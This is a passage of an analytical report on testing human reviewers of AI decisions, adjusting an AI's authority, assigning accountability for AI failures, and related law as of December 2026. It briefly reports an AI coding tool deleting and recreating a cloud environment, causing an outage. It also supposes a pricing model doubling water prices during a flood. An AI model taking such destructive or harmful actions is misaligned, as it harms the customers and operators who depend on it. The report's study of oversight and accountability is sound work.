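The most direct test of reviewers is to plant errors and count how many they miss. Someone outside the review team changes a few of the model's recommendations and mixes them with ordinary cases, and a safeguard stops the planted ones from taking effect. The errors should include wrong figures, missing information, broken rules and decisions that apply a trade-off the firm has abandoned. Reviewers should know that the firm runs such tests, but not when.

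The firm has to count false alarms as well as catches, since a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every error. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. Experts caught 44% of them and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. If reviewers with those rates check a model that is wrong in 8% of cases, they will report an error rate of

0.44 × 8% + 0.10 × 92% ≈ 12.7%.

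Reviewers who wrongly flag 10% of correct decisions would report a 10% error rate even if the model were perfect, so their reports barely distinguish a perfect model from one that makes thousands of mistakes. Once the firm knows both this false-alarm rate and the share of real mistakes the reviewers catch, here 44%, it can correct the reported error rate of 12.7%. It subtracts the false-alarm rate and divides by the difference between the two rates: (12.7 − 10)/(0.44 − 0.10) ≈ 8%. The correction also makes the margin of error about three times as wide, so improving the reviewers' accuracy helps more than adjusting their results afterward.

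The test should measure the final outcome of each case. In *EduPanel*, experts often disagreed with a planted error but left their own rating unchanged. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. For companies that use AI to monitor other AI, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) similarly proposes measuring the share of planted flaws that neither the automated monitors nor the human reviewers identify.

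Another test measures automation bias separately from ordinary mistakes. Reviewers decide a case without seeing the model's answer, then see it and may change their own. The firm counts how often reviewers switch from a right answer to the model's wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, takes this measure from an earlier review of research. The firm should also count how often the model's answer leads reviewers to correct a mistake, because advice that does more good than harm may be worth keeping. For the random sample of 400, reviewers should record their own answers before seeing the model's.

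### What review costs

Reviewing 400 cases at 15 minutes each takes 100 hours, or about two hours a week over a year, and costs £4,000 at £40 an hour. Halving the margin of error would require 1,600 cases and 400 hours. If a wrong refusal does £50 of harm on average and the review helps the firm lower its error rate by one percentage point, it prevents 1,000 wrong refusals and £50,000 of harm. Such a review isn't worthwhile for one store's bread, where an automatic count of sell-outs is enough.

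The first checks on a case are usually the most valuable. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on drafts that each contained nine financial figures. Some drafts had one planted error. The reviewer caught a third of the errors with one lookup in the companies' accounts, about twice as many as a random lookup would catch, and all of them with nine lookups. Human reviewers may search differently, but they too can start with the items most likely to be wrong.

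Using AI as the reviewer lowers the cost but introduces its own blind spots. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that language models checking AI-written clinical notes were poor at noticing omissions, and none of five attempted remedies solved the problem. The paper reports that doctors in the study by Biro and colleagues also missed many omissions, but no more often than they missed other errors.

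A firm can also save money by having people review only the cases that an AI flags, but then nobody sees the errors that the AI misses. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this choice for US food-aid payments. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, reviewing only flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions down to the target error rate. Adding ordinary review of other cases raised the number to 25. With an AI that flagged every detectable error, 21 jurisdictions reached the target without the added review and 27 with it. Paying for some random checks of unflagged cases is therefore worthwhile, even when the AI is good.

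### Adjusting authority as evidence arrives

Most reviews end in a decision to keep a model, fix it or stop it. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes adjusting the model's authority continuously. The firm keeps an established method running as a reference and acts on a weighted average of the two recommendations:

action = *α* × AI recommendation + (1 − *α*) × reference recommendation.

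The weight *α* runs from 0, where the firm ignores the AI, to 1, where it follows the AI completely. If the reference method recommends 380 loaves and a new AI model recommends 420, the chain orders 390 when *α* is 0.25 and 410 when it is 0.75.

The weight depends partly on what the firm believes about current conditions, which it updates using Bayes' rule. Suppose the chain thinks there is a 10% chance that demand has been disrupted, and the AI's reading of the latest news puts 70% on disruption and 30% on normal demand. The updated chance is

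0.7 × 0.1 / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 21%.

A single alarming report therefore only partly changes the chain's belief. Dixon then combines three things into a measure called Belief-at-Risk: how uncertain the belief is, how sharply it has just changed, and how much harm could follow. When this measure is high, giving the AI more weight carries a larger penalty. The AI's stated confidence alone does not give it authority. The firm sets the size of the penalty according to its risk tolerance, separately from any estimate of the AI's reliability.

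Dixon compared this policy with five simpler ones in simulations. Dixon's policy scored best when the AI was fragile, improving or good, but a simpler rule that moved quickly towards the reference did better when the AI was persistently poor. The comparison favours Dixon's policy because the score was the objective that the policy is designed to maximise. Dixon also replayed historical market data, but did not test the policy inside a working firm, where staff might react to a model whose authority keeps changing.

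The method suits quantities such as orders and budgets better than yes-or-no decisions, because a decision such as dismissing an employee cannot be carried out in part. The firm must also maintain the reference method, which may be the system it hoped to retire.

Adjusting the weight can also change a trade-off by accident. Suppose the AI model orders bread at the 67% quantile, or 417 loaves, while the old method orders the median of 400. With equal weights, the chain orders about 408 loaves, which is the 58% quantile. This implies that one missing loaf is as bad as 1.4 leftover ones. Nobody chose that trade-off, and it will shift whenever new evidence about accuracy changes the weight. The chain can avoid this by combining the two demand forecasts first and then applying the quantile the decision owner approved.

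## Keeping named people accountable for the consequences

Business leaders disagree about who should answer for an AI system's serious mistakes. Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026) presents a survey by the Wharton School, the business school of the University of Pennsylvania, and the research firm GBK Collective. According to Business Wire's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026), they questioned 1,416 leaders and employees of American companies. One question was who should be responsible if an AI agent made a consequential mistake. Entrepreneur's *Who’s at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?*, which puts the number of business leaders in the survey at more than 1,000, reports these answers:

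| Who should answer | Share |
|---|---|
| The employee using the AI | About a quarter |
| That employee's manager | About a quarter |
| The company's risk team | About a quarter |
| The AI vendor | About 10% |
| Not sure | About 10% |

The common answers did not include the executive who decided to give the AI the task. Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between companies, since an employee who sets up a tool alone has more control over it than one who has to use it. But many firms do not seem to have considered the question. Jeremy Korst, who helped lead the study, said most senior leaders he asks say they have never thought about it, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, a Vietnamese report that draws on Bloomberg.

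It can be hard to decide who is accountable for an automated system's mistake, as one incident shows. An employee of a large American retailer used AI to automate customer emails and made a mistake in the instructions. In under six hours, the software sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 customers. The employee made the initial mistake, but somebody had also let the software send thousands of emails without a limit or a trial run. Entrepreneur attributes the story to an executive at Teramind, a company that sells employee-monitoring software, and does not name the retailer.

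In a survey by the pay consultancy Pearl Meyer, only 34% of top executives said it was consistently clear who made decisions about AI, compared with 53% of board members (Gerut, 2026, *Companies are spending trillions on AI*). An earlier Pearl Meyer survey of 108 executives and directors found that 90% of directors thought top executives and their direct reports should lead on AI (Fortune, 2026). Executives were split between the top team as a group (32%), individual business leaders (27%), the level below the top team (22%) and functional departments (17%).

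### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody is responsible for what a learning machine does. On the ordinary view, people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they could predict and control it. The maker or operator of a machine with fixed instructions usually can. But a machine that keeps learning changes its own behaviour, so its programmer cannot predict it and its operator may be unable to correct it. Matthias thought it unjust to blame either of them. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

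Suppose the grocery chain's pricing model learns that people keep buying bottled water during floods even when the price rises. The next time a town floods, the model doubles the price. The programmer never wrote such a rule, the pricing manager never saw the new price, and the store manager could not change it. On Matthias's account, perhaps none of them is responsible.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a different failure in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that in a complex automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

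One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, and the operators took it to mean the valve had closed. A presidential commission called the operators' actions the major factor in the accident, although it also faulted their training and the design of the control room.

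Both accounts start from a mismatch between responsibility and control, but they predict different outcomes. In the flood example, the chain would blame nobody if there were a responsibility gap, but it would discipline the store manager whose name is on the shelf label if there were a moral crumple zone. The second outcome is easy to imagine in firms that require human approval, because the approver is the obvious person to blame, even if they had no time to check. In the Wharton survey, 48% of managers let AI do work that a person must approve before it takes effect, Báo Hà Tĩnh reports.

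Senior people can end up in the same position. *Executivos de TI esperam responder por falhas de agentes de IA* (Estado de Minas, 2026) describes a May 2026 survey of 1,001 American IT decision-makers, commissioned by the software company Workato. Three in four believed IT leaders would take the blame if an agent broke company policy, exposed data or harmed a customer, yet six in ten agreed that IT had never formally approved most of the agents in use. Workato benefits from this worry because it sells tools for controlling agents, but IBM found something similar. *CIOs are being held accountable for AI they don't fully control* (2026) reports that in IBM's survey of 2,000 technology executives, two-thirds of chief information and technology officers were answerable for AI they did not fully control.

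### Whether responsibility stays with whoever delegated

The usual reply to Matthias is that whoever delegated the decision remains responsible for the result. Donna Wilczek, an executive at the software company Basware, says in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* that "accountability follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake."

The reply works well for the flood. Anyone could have foreseen that a model built to maximise revenue would charge desperate people more, even though nobody could have predicted the price of water in that town on that day. The pricing director could have capped price rises, but either chose not to or never asked about it. Similarly, the chain can work out before launch that a median target will produce about 50 undeserved warnings a quarter, though it cannot know which store managers will receive them. Anyone who can foresee and control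 that rate is responsible for it.

Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a proposal by three Harvard researchers to model responsibility for AI on medieval English rules about dogs. An owner is responsible for a dog even without being able to predict each bite, and a more dangerous dog calls for stricter rules. The comparison fails for systems without an owner, such as a free model that thousands of developers have copied and changed. Responsibility is clearer when a firm runs such a model in its own business, because the firm chose to use it.

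The reply is harder to apply when a company delegates through several small decisions instead of one. The grocery chain's bread forecast became a way to judge staff in several steps, each taken by a different department. No one person chose the outcome, but the chain's senior managers could have required approval for each new use of the forecast. They are responsible for not doing so, though that is a weaker charge than choosing to warn managers based on the forecast.

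Pressure from management to use AI also makes it unclear who delegated. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) recounts that Amazon told its engineers to use its AI coding tool for at least 80% of their weekly work. Weeks later, the tool deleted and recreated a cloud environment, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon blamed user error in setting access controls. If people are responsible for what they choose to delegate, whoever set the 80% target shares responsibility with the engineers who ran the tool.

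A vendor may also hide a defect or change a model without notice. The firm that bought the model still owes its customers a remedy, but it would be unfair to blame a manager who tested it properly and had no way to find the fault. So the reply closes most of the gap for firms as a whole, but it doesn't settle which people within a firm should be held accountable. Unless the firm decides that beforehand, the blame will tend to fall on whoever was closest to the failure.

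### What a decision owner needs

A decision owner needs the power to change the trade-off and to stop the model without permission from anyone whose results depend on the model. The owner also needs enough time to review its use. If one executive is responsible for 200 uses of models and each takes two hours a quarter to review, the reviews take 400 of the roughly 490 working hours in the quarter. That executive will sign most of the reviews without reading them, so the firm should divide ownership among the people who run each process.

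ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* reports a British survey by the research company GWI in which 34% of business leaders said responsibility for a wrong decision based on AI was shared, 23% named the organisation, 22% the AI provider and 20% the employee. In IT Brew's *Who’s accountable when there’s an AI disaster?* (2025), Nathan Olson, a consultant at Baker Tilly, recommends a collaborative approach but also wants to know "who's accountable for each way" a system can fail. A group can discuss the risks as long as one named person is accountable for each kind of failure.

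That name should belong to a human. Emma Wiles of Boston University and her colleagues gave 1,261 managers documents with planted errors and told them that the author was an AI tool, a human colleague or an AI team member called Alex-3. SUCCESS's *Why Treating AI Like an Employee Backfires at Work* (2026) reports that the labels made little difference overall. But managers whose companies already treated AI as an employee checked work attributed to Alex-3 16% less intensively than work attributed to the tool. Those companies may differ in other ways, so the result is only suggestive. In the same survey, 23% of managers said their company listed AI agents on its organisation chart.

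Three arrangements make the owner's role more than a title:

- **Separate people build and challenge the model.** The challenger should not report to the builder or the owner, and should be able to take a disagreement to someone senior to both.
- **The owner signs a record of the trade-off.** The signature should cover a specific exchange rate and the reasons for it, since a statement that the model "has passed review" commits the owner to nothing.
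- **Pay covers both sides of the trade-off.** Otherwise the owner profits from improving one side at the expense of the other.

Suppose the chain pays its head of bakery a bonus for reducing waste. The approved Friday order of 417 loaves leaves an average of 26 unsold and falls short by an average of about 9. If she cuts the order to 400, unsold loaves and missing loaves both average 16. Recorded waste falls by 38% and she earns her bonus. But if each missing loaf counts as two leftover loaves, as agreed, the combined total rises from about 44 leftover loaves a day to 48.

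A better bonus would count missing loaves twice. Tills do not record missing loaves, so the chain would have to estimate them from when each shelf emptied. The finance director should approve the rate the bonus uses, because otherwise the head of bakery could raise her own pay by changing it.

*MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of experts whether accountability for agents requires new management approaches, and 69% agreed. The *Review*'s *Agentic AI at Scale* reports that the 25% who disagreed argued that firms can adapt existing methods, and that treating AI as exceptional distracts from the people in charge. Separating duties and signing for decisions are established methods that agents mainly make harder to apply, because someone has to spell out limits that a human employee would understand without being told.

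### Decision owners for the grocery chain's bread

The bread forecast has three uses, and each needs its own owner.

| Use | Decision owner | What the owner signs for | What happens if the owner stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily orders | Head of bakery | Two leftover loaves for one missing loaf | Stores repeat the order from the same day last week |
| Monthly sales targets | Sales director | A target that stores miss half the time | The previous targets stay in force |
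| Warnings to store managers | Head of human resources | About 48 undeserved warnings a quarter to catch about 10 of 20 careless managers | Area managers visit stores instead |

Few people would sign for those warnings. If the head of human resources refuses, the chain has to change the rule before using it, so in this case the record helps prevent harm.

The data team builds the forecast, and a finance analyst challenges it. The analyst reports to the finance director and earns no bonus for sales or waste. When the buying team stops selling rolls, the change in the product range is flagged on the written list of trade-offs, and the head of bakery has to approve the order quantile again or change it. The analyst gives her a written opinion before she decides, so if she ignores it, there is a record that she knew about the problem.

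The chain can now decide who answers for a failure by asking who could have prevented it. If a data feed repeats yesterday's sales and the shelves are empty by noon, the data team answers for the fault and the head of bakery for the lack of a working fallback. A store manager who knew about a street festival and did not report it answers for the resulting order. A manager whose sales fall because of roadworks that the model did not account for does not answer for the drop. If the analyst shows that most of the warnings are undeserved and human resources keeps sending them, the head of human resources answers for every warning from then on.

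An owner should answer for a failure by explaining what happened, putting it right for the people affected and changing the model or the rule. For the warnings, this means removing them from managers' records and telling the managers. Dismissal should be rare, because owners who expect it have a reason to hide mistakes. In the Workato survey, nearly a quarter of respondents thought they would have to resign or step aside after a serious public incident. More than a third said their company would try to deal with a serious incident without disclosing it, Estado de Minas reports. The survey does not show that expecting to lose a post causes the secrecy.

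### The law in December 2026

A firm's own arrangements for accountability matter because most law on automated decisions concerns how a firm treats an individual, and little of it requires the firm to justify a trade-off.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires | Whether it reaches the trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) | Air Canada; other courts may follow it | Reasonable care that a chatbot's statements are accurate | No, only the one statement |
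| Article 22 of the GDPR | Organisations that use personal data and fall under EU data protection law | A legal ground for fully automated decisions with serious effects, and usually a human review on request | Only indirectly |
| EU AI Act, human oversight | Providers of high-risk AI and organisations that use it | Competent people who can override or stop the system | Partly, through risks to health, safety and basic rights |
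| Platform Work Directive | Member states and, through their laws, platforms such as delivery apps | Human decisions on dismissal, and regular reviews of the system's effects | Yes, for working conditions |

After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly replied that passengers could claim the discount after travelling. *AI acts like an employee* (Collard, 2026) recounts that the airline tried to avoid liability by treating the chatbot as a separate entity. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

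The ruling confirms that a firm cannot pass responsibility to its software, although the tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts. The ruling also gives firms little reason to reconsider how accurate a chatbot should be. If a chatbot misleads one customer in 1,000 and one in 100 of those customers sues and wins C$812, the awards cost the firm less than one cent per conversation.

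Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm may still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, a law allows it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

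Firms could get round the word "solely" by having one company calculate a score and another make the formal decision. The EU's Court of Justice largely closed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender her score. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a staff score bought from another company could count as a decision if an employer relies heavily on it when dismissing people. The Lokken lawsuit centres on a similar dispute over who really decides, though European law does not apply there.

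A person who uses these rights can learn something about how a model weighs their case. In a 2025 ruling on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court said that firms must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied, and suggested showing how different personal data would have changed the result. Such an explanation may reveal a cut-off, but the firm does not have to justify it. Article 22 does not cover the bread order, because it is not a decision about a person.

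Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including employment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products with their own safety laws, such as lifts. Systems already in use at the start date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

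The Act's list includes AI that evaluates workers or helps decide on promotion and dismissal. If the grocery chain operated in the EU, it could use a model to order bread without these duties, but they could apply if it used the same model to judge store managers. A firm that gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose can also take on the heavier duties of a provider. Those include judging whether the remaining risks to health, safety and basic rights are acceptable, which comes close to approving a trade-off, but the Act doesn't cover whether a firm balances waste against empty shelves sensibly.

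The Platform Work Directive, which covers companies that organise work through an app, such as food delivery and taxi services, goes furthest in addressing the trade-offs automated systems make. A platform must tell workers the main factors its systems use and how much each counts. At least every two years, it must involve workers' representatives in evaluating how automated decisions affect working conditions and equal treatment. It must not use the systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health. A delivery app that shortens its target times every week would therefore have to consider whether riders can meet them safely.

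The directive also allows only a human to suspend or close a worker's account. The people who oversee the systems must have authority to override them and protection from dismissal for doing so. But most member states missed the 2 December 2026 deadline for writing these rules into national law. Where a state has not acted, workers generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private platform.

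### Signatures without scrutiny

People given duties like these may sign off on decisions without really checking them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies. He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look safe while shifting blame to their operators. A law could therefore create more moral crumple zones even if it was meant to prevent them.

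An IBM survey of more than 3,000 business leaders in Europe, the Middle East and Africa gives some support to this worry. According to TechRadar's *UK businesses are more excited about AI than ever before*, 98% had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. About 80% said an AI incident had reached their board or top executives in the past year, but only 40% of those organisations planned to change their AI policies in response. Some of the incidents may have been too minor to need a new policy.

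Huang points out that a user may sign off on dozens of an agent's steps, each of them reasonable, without ever approving the outcome they lead to.

There is evidence that accountability can improve checking, depending on what people are accountable for. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people using an automated aid made fewer errors of automation bias when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. A financial reward may not have the same effect, since a bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference in the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues. The 2000 study used a laboratory task, so it is uncertain how long such vigilance would last in an everyday job.

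Firms can also make it harder to sign without thinking by stating in the approval how many errors the signer accepts. The head of human resources can approve "the performance model" without reading anything, but a statement that accepts 48 undeserved warnings a quarter is more difficult to overlook. The challenger can also test that prediction by checking a sample of the quarter's warnings. If the sample indicates that 90 warnings that quarter were undeserved, the owner has to explain the difference.

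The firm should pay for this checking from a central budget. SUCCESS reports that in the experiment by Wiles and her colleagues, 98% of managers in the comparison group asked for a further review when it was free, but only 45% did when it had a cost. An owner whose department pays for each review will probably order fewer of them.

Green proposes requiring organisations to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that people can oversee it as planned, before they start. A firm can gather that evidence by planting errors and testing whether reviewers catch them. If reviewers miss most of the errors, the firm should not count their approval as a safeguard, and the decision owner should narrow what the model may do until the checks improve.
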